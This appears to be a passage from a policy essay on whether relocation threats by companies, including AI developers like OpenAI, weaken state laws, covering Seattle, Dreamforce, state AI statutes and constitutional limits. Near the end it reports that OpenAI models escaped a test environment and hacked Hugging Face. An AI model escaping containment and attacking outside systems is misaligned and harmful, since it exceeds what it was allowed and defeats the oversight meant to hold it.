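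Comparing Seattle with Bellevue exaggerates the damage, because a company that moves 1,000 jobs from Seattle to Bellevue widens the gap between them by 2,000 even though the region has lost none. Mayor Katie Wilson also blamed remote work and changes in the technology industry, and GeekWire noted that office values had also fallen in San Francisco, Portland and Chicago. *Downtown Seattle lost 13,000 jobs in a year* (Cook, 2026) reports more recent figures, in which Seattle lost 18,000 jobs between 2024 and 2025 and Bellevue gained just over 5,300, so most of the lost jobs probably did not go to Bellevue.

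The departures have still worried the city. A study it commissioned found that Seattle's taxes penalize companies for hiring senior, highly paid workers (Bishop, 2026, *Seattle economic study finds strong tech assets, a risky concentration*). Wilson's proposed budget leaves the payroll tax rates unchanged to give employers some stability (Schlosser, 2026, *Facing 'seismic shifts' in tech sector, Seattle mayor freezes JumpStart tax rates*). Companies won a full repeal in 2018 through a threat and a referendum campaign, but years of job losses have so far led only to a proposed freeze, perhaps because the city now depends on the $388 million it expects from the tax this year.

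### Dreamforce and the streets of San Francisco

Salesforce has held Dreamforce, its annual conference, in San Francisco since 2003. In August 2023, two weeks before that year's event, Marc Benioff told the San Francisco Chronicle that if homelessness and drug use affected it, "it may be the last Dreamforce" in the city. Benioff had supported a tax on large companies, including his own, to pay for homelessness programs, and he made the threat while discussing a $1 million donation to the Salvation Army, according to SFist (2023).

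Benioff expected the event to bring 40,000 people and $57 million to downtown, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *San Francisco May Lose Lucrative Tech Conference Because of Drugs and Homelessness*. *Will Dreamforce Move Away From San Francisco?* (McCarthy, 2023), published on a website for Salesforce users, put its value at over $100 million. Benioff's estimate comes to about $1,425 per visitor over three days. That is plausible for visitors who pay for a hotel, but many attendees at San Francisco technology events live nearby.

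City officials worked to make the conference run smoothly, according to KTVU's *SF officials work to ensure 'Dreamforce 2023' goes off without a hitch* (2023). A court order limited their options by restricting the clearing of homeless encampments. During the event, Benioff said he had put "a lot of pressure on the city" and was happy with the result. Fortune (2023) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom told him on stage, "We're sucking up to you, we want to keep you here."

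Prevue Meetings (2023), an events trade publication, concluded that the threat "appears to have worked." But it also noted that Benioff had reported no safety problems at the 2022 conference, and that Google had held a large conference in San Francisco a few weeks before Dreamforce without reported trouble. The streets around the convention center may already have been fine during big events. The city was also preparing for a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders that November, which gave it another reason to clean up.

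Salesforce kept Dreamforce in San Francisco in 2024 and 2025. Shortly before the 2025 event, Benioff again complained about safety and suggested sending in the National Guard. He later apologized for the suggestion.

Benioff was asking for better enforcement and services, which required no change in the law. Officials could satisfy him by sending more police and cleaners to a few blocks for three days and then withdrawing them, so he gained at most a few days of better conditions. But he could repeat the threat every year, whereas Amazon lost its leverage over Block 18 once it had built the tower. A company that wants to weaken a safety law needs the legislature to amend it, which is harder to achieve but lasts longer.

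### How much an AI developer's conference is worth

It is unclear whether any frontier AI developer has moved a conference, or threatened to, over a state law. Most of them would have little to withhold. OpenAI expected about 1,500 developers at its 2025 DevDay in San Francisco. At Benioff's figure of $1,425 per visitor, they would bring the city about $2 million, though the actual amount is probably lower because DevDay lasts only one day. OpenAI's San Francisco offices matter far more to the city.

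Google is an exception because it runs a large trade show for its cloud computing customers. That show was the conference held shortly before Dreamforce in 2023, and Google moved it to Las Vegas the following year. California's AI safety bills can't have caused the move, since Google had chosen Las Vegas before legislators introduced the first major bill in February 2024.

Few voters would miss a trade show, even a large one, the way North Carolinians would have missed college basketball. The loss would also fall mainly on one city, and most legislators voting on a state AI law represent other places.

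## Whether moving frees a firm from a state's AI law

Amazon can avoid Seattle's payroll tax on a job by moving it across the lake to Bellevue. An AI developer would gain much less from moving its offices, because none of the five AI laws that California, New York, Illinois and Colorado have passed since 2024 depends on where a company has its headquarters. The share of a law's cost that moving avoids, which the earlier model calls s, is therefore close to zero. It isn't exactly zero, because a move might weaken a few duties that matter for safety.

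### Whom each law covers

| Law | Deciding words | What the test depends on |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" | Training a large enough model, in any place |
| New York RAISE Act | "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State" | Building, offering or running the model in New York |
| Illinois SB 315 | "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model" | Training a large enough model, in any place |
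| Colorado AI Act (2024) | "a person doing business in this state" | Doing business in Colorado |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | "a person doing business in Colorado" | Doing business in Colorado |

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a developer without mentioning California. The $500 million revenue threshold for its heaviest duties also counts sales outside the state, so a developer can't get under it just by selling less to Californians. Read literally, the law would bind a Paris laboratory with no American customers.

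Courts are unlikely to go that far. California's courts presume that a state statute covers only conduct in California unless the legislature clearly meant otherwise, and Illinois courts used a similar presumption to limit the biometric privacy act to events that happen mainly in Illinois. But a developer with customers in California would have trouble relying on this presumption because it offers its model there. Crowell & Moring's lawyers conclude that the three safety laws cover "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world."

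New York's law has a geographic limit. The New York State Senate's text defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party, so selling one subscription in Buffalo should be enough to bring a firm under the law. Training or running the model in a New York data center is also enough, even if nobody in the state can buy it.

That second route gives siting a small role. A developer may use a new model internally before releasing it, and the RAISE Act requires regular summaries of the risks from such use. The developer could avoid that duty by training and running the model entirely outside New York, though it might also have to keep staff in a New York office from using it. The exemption would end when the developer released the model to New Yorkers.

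The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed version of SB 315 combines the two approaches. Its definition of a developer doesn't mention location. A separate section bars a large developer from building, offering or running a frontier model even partly in Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. A developer that doesn't file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

Colorado uses an older and vaguer test, which is whether a company is "doing business" in the state. Courts generally interpret that phrase broadly, according to the law firm Davis Graham & Stubbs, and ArentFox Schiff warned in *Colorado Takes Lead in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that the 2024 act could apply to companies "wherever located" that deal with Colorado residents. The 2026 replacement keeps the test and also protects some people outside the state, such as someone in Utah who applies to a Colorado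 employer for a job in Denver.

The maker of a general chatbot can avoid most of the new Colorado law without moving anyone, by rewriting its usage policy, which costs far less than closing an office. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* doesn't cover such a chatbot if the policy forbids using it for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, and nobody markets or configures it for them.

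### A move from San Francisco to Texas

Suppose that in 2028, when all the surviving laws are in force, a large developer moves its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin and keeps its customers in every state.

| Law | Duties that end | Duties that remain |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Possibly whistleblower protections for staff in Texas | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports, summaries of internal risks |
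| New York RAISE Act | None | The same kinds of documents, faster incident reports, and a disclosure statement |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | New York's duties, plus the yearly audit |
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | None, had it taken effect | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination; information for business customers |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | None | Documentation for Colorado businesses that use its tools for important decisions |

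The move would create some paperwork, because New York and Illinois both require developers to give their principal place of business in the disclosure statement and to renew the statement when that information changes.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three safety laws and describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer can meet these requirements from any city, which makes compliance easier but also means that they still apply if it moves to Texas.

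The whistleblower rules are different because they concern employees. SB 53 forbids a developer from retaliating against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents for reporting a serious danger. The law doesn't specify where those employees must work, and one way for a developer to comply is to post a notice in all its workplaces. Still, a California court might well hesitate to apply the state's labor code to someone who lives in Austin and works for an Austin company. Illinois's similar rule would face the same difficulty.

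Losing this protection would matter more than its place in the statute suggests, because California relies largely on developers' reports about their own models, and an employee may be the only person who knows that a report is false.

To escape the laws completely, the developer would have to withdraw its service from the states that passed them. State senator Scott Wiener made this point in 2024, when companies warned that an earlier California bill would drive them away. California, New York and Illinois have about a fifth of the US population. Connecticut now regulates frontier developers too, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). A developer is unlikely to give up that many customers to avoid publishing documents and paying an auditor.

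### The constitutional limit

The US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not obstruct that commerce, even when Congress has not passed a law. This doctrine is called the dormant commerce clause. If it prevented California from regulating companies in Texas, a company could escape California's AI law by moving there.

The clearest violation is a law that favors a state's own businesses over outsiders. The AI laws mostly treat the two alike. New York exempts academic research only at colleges in the state, but few universities, if any, could afford to train a frontier model.

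A harder question is how far a state can affect business beyond its borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers were confined in very small pens. California imports nearly all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers challenging the ban argued that they couldn't practically separate the pork bound for California from the rest.

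All nine justices rejected the producers' main argument, that the Constitution almost always forbids a law whose practical effect is to control business in other states. Schmitt's *Rethinking the Scope of State Power* describes this as overruling "an obscure line" of earlier cases. The Court itself said those cases had really concerned discrimination against outsiders.

A second argument is still available under *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 case that lets courts strike down an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The pork producers lost on this point too, five to four, but the justices in the majority disagreed about why, and six of the nine wanted to keep the test.

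Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, thinks some AI laws are more vulnerable than the pork law. He argued in *Notice & Comment*, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, that farmers can build new pens for pork sold in California, but training a second frontier model for one state would be a billion-dollar project. A state that changes how developers train a model therefore changes the model for everyone. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) adds that training takes months and that developers can't easily divide it by state.

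This is a good argument against a law that dictates how to train a model or how safe it must be. It is much weaker against the three safety laws, because a developer can publish a framework and report an incident without training a different model for each state. Frazier also wrote before New York dropped its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. And the pork producers lost their case even though making a separate product was difficult for them.

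The Illinois audit probably imposes the largest burden, and a court would have to weigh that burden against the benefit to Illinois. Challengers could argue that these laws mainly protect people elsewhere. The Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* quotes the sponsor of a New York AI bill, who wanted to keep "everyone in the city, state, country, and world safe." That includes New Yorkers, and protecting residents from a cyberattack is an ordinary reason for a state to legislate. Even a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, accepts that the dormant commerce clause "isn't an obstacle to all state AI regulation."

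*Ross* also left room to challenge state laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions between people with no connection to the state. Our Texas developer is connected to California through its customers, but its unreleased models, used only by staff in Austin, have a weaker connection. California's demand for summaries of internal risks is therefore probably the reporting duty most open to challenge after a move.

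### Leaving the country

A developer could also threaten to leave the United States. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argues in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* that the president could and probably would block such a move.

To escape the US government's influence, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and model weights. Federal export controls cover advanced AI chips, and taking those chips abroad counts as an export even if the company doesn't sell them. The president can tighten those controls without a vote in Congress. After declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the president can also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to freeze assets and block transactions that involve a foreign interest.

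The company could hardly leave in secret. Redwood Research notes that smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, whereas a frontier developer would need to move millions. If the company left its chips behind, it would have to find new ones while the government pressed manufacturers and banks to refuse its business. It would probably lose its place among the leading developers.

The argument is convincing for a company that tries to move everything against the president's wishes, though the emergency powers may be less certain than the export controls. The law granting those powers requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, and a company's own wish to leave doesn't obviously qualify. The law also exempts "informational materials", which a company might claim includes model weights. Redwood Research says the court ruling against President Trump's tariffs is different because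 tariffs are taxes, not restrictions on transactions. It also concedes that it found no good estimates of how much of each developer's computing power is in the United States.

Smaller moves are harder to rule out. A developer that wants to punish California could open its next research office in Toronto without moving its chips to Canada, and California would lose those jobs just as it would if the office opened in Austin. An administration that opposes state AI laws might also rather press California to change its law than punish the company.

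Moving abroad would not help a company escape state rules any more than moving to Texas would. A Toronto company with customers in Los Angeles would still have to comply with California's SB 53.

### Waiting for Congress

Federal preemption would remove a state's rules without anyone moving. President Trump's December 2025 executive order tried to achieve this through lawsuits and funding conditions. A Justice Department task force was to argue, among other things, that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Commerce Department was to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.

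An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and *Ross* makes the interstate commerce argument difficult. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warned that the New York and California laws could conflict with the federal effort. But New York finished amending its law three months after the order, and Illinois enacted a stricter one that summer, so neither the lawsuits nor the grants seem to have deterred them much. Colorado may have felt more pressure. In April 2026, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the state's 2024 act, and Colorado replaced the act a month later.

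Congress could settle the matter but had not done so by early December 2026. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* recounts that the 2025 budget bill originally included a provision to block state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

The proposals of 2026 would add federal rules instead of only blocking state ones. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), it would build on the states' frontier laws and make such rules national. By late July the House also had the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, described as potentially the first comprehensive national framework for frontier models. Senator Maria Cantwell had her own framework by October. Londono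 (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argued that any federal framework must override state laws because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing.

Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will have to start again in the next one, where Democrats will control both houses. Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that many members want strict rules, but a bill must also survive a possible veto from a president who prefers light ones. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard.

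A developer that expects preemption has less reason to move, because it pays for the move immediately and benefits only while the state law lasts. Suppose a law costs it $10 million a year, and a $30 million move would free it from the whole law. If the law lasts ten years, moving avoids $100 million in costs. But if there is a 50% chance each year that Congress will override the law, the developer can expect to pay for only about two years, or $20 million, which is less than the cost of moving. In practice, moving to Texas avoids hardly any of the law's cost, so the developer has even less reason to move.

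Lobbying Congress is also more efficient, because one federal act could replace every state's rules at once, though it might not remove the duties those rules impose. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state bills that became law were the more modest ones, which mirror what the industry already does, and suggests that they could serve as a blueprint for a federal framework.

Expecting preemption may also weaken the state's resolve. A governor who thinks Congress will soon override a safety law gives up less by dropping it, so even an unconvincing threat to move might succeed. But a state that keeps its law may influence the federal one.

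### What a strict state could still lose

A company can avoid a state because of its AI law even if moving wouldn't free the company from that law. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many people in the technology industry thought the 2024 act would make companies avoid doing business in Colorado. A coalition letter quoted in the Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* predicted that SB 1047, the earlier California bill, would have "a chilling effect on AI research and development in California."

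This worry is most plausible when it concerns future laws. A founder choosing between San Francisco and Austin may see SB 53 as a sign that California will later adopt taxes or workplace rules that do depend on location. The state's attorney general can also get witnesses and documents more easily when a company's staff are in California. These considerations would rarely make an established lab move, but either could decide a close choice about where to put the next hundred engineers.

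Giroud and Rauh's tax study suggests such an effect could exist, since firms still cut a few workplaces even where moving saved them little tax. But the fines in the safety laws are much smaller than a modest tax increase, so a safety law alone would probably have only a small effect. That effect would also be very hard to detect, because rents, salaries and the supply of researchers also influence where firms locate.

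The coalition also wrote in its letter that the chilling effect might extend across the United States, which fits poorly with a loss to one state. If a California law slows research everywhere, companies gain little by leaving California. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Reason, a libertarian magazine, that any comprehensive California law would probably become the national standard, partly because of the size of the state's market. That is an argument against letting California write the rules, but it also implies that a company can't avoid them by moving to Texas.

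Colorado's test could matter more to a small company, which might serve so few Coloradans that it could stop serving the state. But having an office there adds little to the company's duties under the 2026 law. A Denver startup that sells hiring software only to companies with no business in Colorado does not owe any of its customers the documents the law requires. It would gain almost nothing under that law by moving to Texas, though its founders might leave anyway if they disliked Colorado's politics or expected stricter laws later.

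## California: OpenAI's warnings and its promise to stay

OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. In 2024 it warned that a California AI safety bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, and in 2025 its leaders reportedly discussed moving the company. It never publicly threatened to leave, and in October 2025 it promised the state's attorney general that it would stay.

### The letter against SB 1047

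State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of AI models above a certain size and cost to take "reasonable care" to keep a model from causing a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or contributing to more than $500 million in damage. Developers would also have needed to be able to shut their models down and to send the attorney general a statement of compliance, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the bill would have made companies legally liable for harm caused by their models.

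Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on August 21, 2024, to oppose SB 1047. In the letter, OpenAI (2024) argued mainly that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because the risks involve national security. It also warned that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state."

Kwon was predicting what other people would do. He didn't say that OpenAI would leave, name a building or set a date. He quoted a letter that Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, had sent to Wiener two weeks earlier, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Lofgren saw "a real risk that companies will decide to incorporate in other jurisdictions" or not release their models in California. Neither was a siting threat. OpenAI's nonprofit parent was already a Delaware corporation, and withholding models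 from Californians would mean withdrawing a service.

The nearest thing to a siting threat came from an unnamed person familiar with OpenAI's real estate plans, who told Bloomberg that the company had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty about California's regulations. If the account was accurate, the pause did OpenAI little harm, much like Amazon's two-week pause on its Seattle tower. OpenAI took another 315,000 square feet of offices in the city's Mission Bay district the same year, according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025).

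Senator Scott Wiener replied the same day. His office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), calls the exit warning a "tired argument" that makes no sense because the bill would bind any company doing business in California. Wiener added that the technology industry had predicted departures over the state's data privacy law, and that they never happened. He pointed out that Kwon hadn't criticized any provision of the bill.

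The reply applies better to companies than to the engineers and entrepreneurs Kwon wrote about, who might still have taken the bill as a sign of stricter laws to come. Some critics also feared that large developers would stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and build on. But a startup in Austin would lose access to them too, so being there would not help.

Wiener had amended the bill the week before Kwon's letter, so the letter could not have prompted the changes. He removed criminal penalties, added protection for small open-source developers and dropped a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic had said it would support the bill if Wiener made some of these changes. At least in this case, Anthropic's objections to specific clauses had more visible influence on the text than OpenAI's prediction of an exodus.

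The warning didn't stop the legislature either. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, the assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the senate then approved the final version 29 to 9 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*).

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if no one used the model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

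Newsom did not mention companies leaving in his message. He noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public. But he rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted," especially if Congress did nothing.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, did not believe Newsom really thought the bill covered too little. He thought the governor had more likely responded to heavy lobbying and done what was best for his own career. Newsom's stated reasons fit together awkwardly, since a bill that also covered small models would have burdened many more companies.

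But Newsom could have given in to lobbying without believing that any company would leave. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, opposed the bill, as did other Democrats in Congress, venture capitalists, most of the large technology companies and Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher with a startup of her own.

The argument that companies would leave was probably a minor reason for Newsom's veto. He didn't mention it, but his silence proves as little as Deal's denial did in Georgia. The better evidence is that a year later he signed another safety law that bound the same companies wherever they had their offices. He can't have thought that every such law would drive them away, though he may have feared that the heavier duties in SB 1047 would.

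### The cost of leaving the Bay Area

OpenAI's own letter gives good reason to doubt its warning, because in it the company wrote that many of the industry's leading developers, entrepreneurs and researchers "live and work here." OpenAI later agreed to a similar statement in its memorandum with the attorney general, that it grew "in large part because California is its home" and because the state gave it access to talent.

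This concentration makes a headquarters hard to move. An OpenAI researcher who doesn't want to live in Texas can keep the same house and take a job at Anthropic, across town, or at Google, an hour's drive away. California generally doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded a rival, Thinking Machines Lab, in San Francisco.

Suppose a hypothetical developer has 3,000 employees in San Francisco and 10% of them refuse to move. If each costs $1 million to replace, the developer loses $300 million, which is 300 times the maximum fine for one violation of California's current safety law. That figure excludes the months of delay and the advantage to rivals that hire those employees.

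Moving only the official headquarters would avoid most of this cost, but the state would then keep most of the jobs and have less reason to give in.

### Talk of leaving over the restructuring

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California. The dispute this time was about the company's structure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, later set up a for-profit arm to raise money, and now wanted to turn that arm into a more conventional company in which investors could own shares. About $19 billion in funding depended on the change, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*.

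Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, was investigating the plan because the state supervises charities and their assets. He could sue to block it or demand conditions. Foundations, nonprofits and labor unions had formed a coalition to urge him to act. Hoodline, citing the Journal, described OpenAI's leaving California as a "last ditch effort" in case the regulators rejected the plan.

OpenAI told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was proud to be a California company and had "no plans to leave." That is consistent with the report, since executives can discuss leaving without planning to do it. But the private conversations described in the report didn't commit OpenAI to leaving. The company had named no destination and could drop the idea without embarrassment.

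OpenAI's leases also suggested that it would stay. It had about 800,000 square feet in Mission Bay, including 486,600 subleased from Uber. If it had left, it might have found other tenants for the space, but it would have had to do so while also recruiting new researchers.

Investors could withdraw the $19 billion if the restructuring failed, which would hurt OpenAI's plans for data centers. That risk gave OpenAI a far stronger motive to leave California than a safety law would. Even a small chance that moving would save the restructuring might have justified the cost.

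Moving probably would not have rescued OpenAI, though. California's charity law also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, and OpenAI would have kept doing both during any move. Bonta could have gone to court as soon as the company started to move. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, was also reviewing the plan because OpenAI was incorporated there, and a new office in Texas would not have affected that review. In the earlier model's terms, s was small even though C was enormous.

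### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI and Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding, dated October 27, 2025, that let the restructuring go ahead (California Attorney General, 2025). A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would control a new for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. The foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*.

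| Paragraph | What OpenAI agreed to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the company in California | Subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law |
| 9 | Give the nonprofit's safety committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety decisions | The committee belongs to the nonprofit, not the state |
| 10 | Keep the committee's chair off the company's board | Other members may sit on both boards |
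| 11 | Let the committee halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk limits | Nothing says when it must do so |
| 19(d) | Give 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to move either headquarters out of California | The attorney general gets no veto |

The promise in paragraph 1 is limited. Directors of a Delaware corporation must act in its interest, and the nonprofit's directors must also pursue its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. If they concluded that a California law hindered that mission, they could argue that the memorandum allowed them to leave. The paragraph also covers only the headquarters. The memorandum says that OpenAI will keep hiring in California and expand its offices, but this appears in the introductory statements and includes no numbers.

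The notice period gives the attorney general time to react. OpenAI must supply all the material facts, and the 21 days don't begin until the notice is complete. Bonta's office can hire experts at OpenAI's expense. It could then negotiate, or ask a San Francisco court to decide whether the directors' reasons were genuine. Both sides accepted that court's authority over disputes, and neither can end the agreement alone.

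Even so, the memorandum sets no penalty for moving. Bonta relied partly on OpenAI's statements when he agreed not to object to the restructuring, so if OpenAI broke its promise, his successor might be able to argue that the approval no longer holds. But a court would be very reluctant to undo the structure of a company with millions of customers and billions of dollars of new investment. The state lost some of its leverage once the restructuring was complete, the reverse of Vernon's obsolescing bargain.

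### Who had leverage over whom

Bonta had the stronger position before the deal because OpenAI needed him not to sue. OpenAI might have lost the funding during a long lawsuit, even if it eventually won. It had already conceded in May 2025, months before the reports about leaving, that the nonprofit would keep control of the company.

California also stood to lose if OpenAI left. According to the memorandum, the company brings the state thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year. That sum is only about 0.02% of California's economy, but the departure of the best-known AI company would have embarrassed any politician who seemed responsible for it.

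Bonta presented the promise as a victory. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists it with two other concessions, one on charitable assets and one on safety. Bonta also told Fortune that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan.

OpenAI gave up little by making this promise, since it had strong reasons to stay anyway. The talk of leaving may have made the promise more valuable to Bonta. If he accepted weaker protection for the charity's assets or for safety in exchange, then the siting threat worked without OpenAI making it in public. PYMNTS's *Newsom Veto Signals Growing Caution on Implementing AI Regulations* (2025), citing the Los Angeles Times, says that Bonta decided not to oppose the plan as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised not to leave. That shows the two coincided, but not what Bonta would have demanded without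 the promise.

Critics thought he could have demanded much more. A coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits wanted OpenAI to transfer its charitable assets to an independent organization. The coalition cited Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets into a for-profit company in the 1990s and later gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a coalition member, told CalMatters that OpenAI's arrangement had "a bazillion conflicts of interest," because the same people could sit on both boards.

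The safety committee is the part of the deal that matters most for AI risk. On paper, it can stop the release of a model that OpenAI's own rules would allow, a power that no California statute gives anyone. The company's board must also consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when it decides safety questions. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said the deal gave the committee a "pretty active role," but that much would depend on its members. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, thought the committee needed more independence. The memorandum requires only one director besides the committee's chair to leave the company's board within a year.

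Bonta obtained safety terms from a company that had discussed leaving. The terms rely heavily on OpenAI's directors to restrain the company, but they are stronger than having no terms, and a regulator who mainly feared losing OpenAI might not have asked for them.

### How SB 53 passed

While Bonta was negotiating, the legislature passed a new safety bill, SB 53, in September 2025. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. After that veto, he had asked a group of researchers to propose guardrails for future legislation. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, helped lead the group, according to Fortune (2024). Senator Scott Wiener then based SB 53 on the group's recommendations, according to his office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*.

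| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut down models under the developer's control | No such duty |
| Liability | Legal liability for harm that models cause | Fines for breaking the law's own duties |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
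| State body | A new Board of Frontier Models | No new board |
| Public computing cluster for researchers | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 kept SB 1047's idea that developers should plan for catastrophic risks, but dropped the duties that would have let the state judge whether a plan was good enough. A developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it complies with SB 53, whereas under SB 1047 the attorney general could have argued that the developer had failed to take reasonable care.

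Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the loss of the safety and liability provisions to tech industry lobbying. The veto must have mattered too, because Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign. If fear that companies would leave contributed to the veto, it also indirectly helped weaken the law. But nobody has shown that SB 53 lost a clause soon after a company threatened to move.

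The timing even suggests that talk of OpenAI leaving had little influence on legislators, who passed SB 53 only days after the Journal's report. OpenAI's leaders were reportedly worried about Bonta's investigation, not this bill, but legislators anxious about losing the company could have waited a year to pass it.

### The veto of the chatbot bill

Newsom vetoed a different AI bill, AB 1064, in October 2025. It would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots, which are designed for personal conversation, if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating. In his veto message, he said the state couldn't prepare young people for a world full of AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether."

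PYMNTS gives another reason, reporting that Newsom acted out of concern that the restrictions might lead technology companies to flee the state. The companies had warned that they might move their headquarters or expand elsewhere. Jim Steyer, chief executive of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, told the Los Angeles Times that the companies "threaten to hurt the economy of California."

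This is good evidence that companies made siting threats, but weaker evidence that Newsom believed them. PYMNTS doesn't quote the governor or his staff about the threats, and Steyer was describing what the companies said. Newsom's stated reason is also more plausible here than in 2024. The bill could have forced a company to block teenagers from a general chatbot if the company couldn't rule out a single harmful conversation, and a governor could sincerely think that went too far.

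Moving wouldn't have helped the companies with this bill either, because it concerned products that California's children use. Around the same time, Newsom also vetoed a bill that depended more on location. The No Robo Bosses Act, SB 7, would have required employers to tell workers before using automated systems to make hiring or promotion decisions. A company could have avoided some of the bill's requirements by hiring outside California. If Newsom was weighing which laws would drive jobs away, he had more reason to worry about SB 7 than about AB 1064 or SB 53.

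He may not have been so careful. A governor who hears the same warning about every bill may come to think of AI regulation in general as bad for business, and veto a few of the more demanding bills for that reason. That effect would be real, but no one could detect it by reading a veto message or comparing drafts.

### Companies ask for stricter rules

By August 2026 OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's rules did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident, but it did. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents.

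OpenAI had obvious reasons to ask for an amendment, since it needed to repair its reputation and could influence the wording by proposing it. It suggested defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose that organization's confidential information. A model that damaged a hospital's computers without exposing any data might not qualify.

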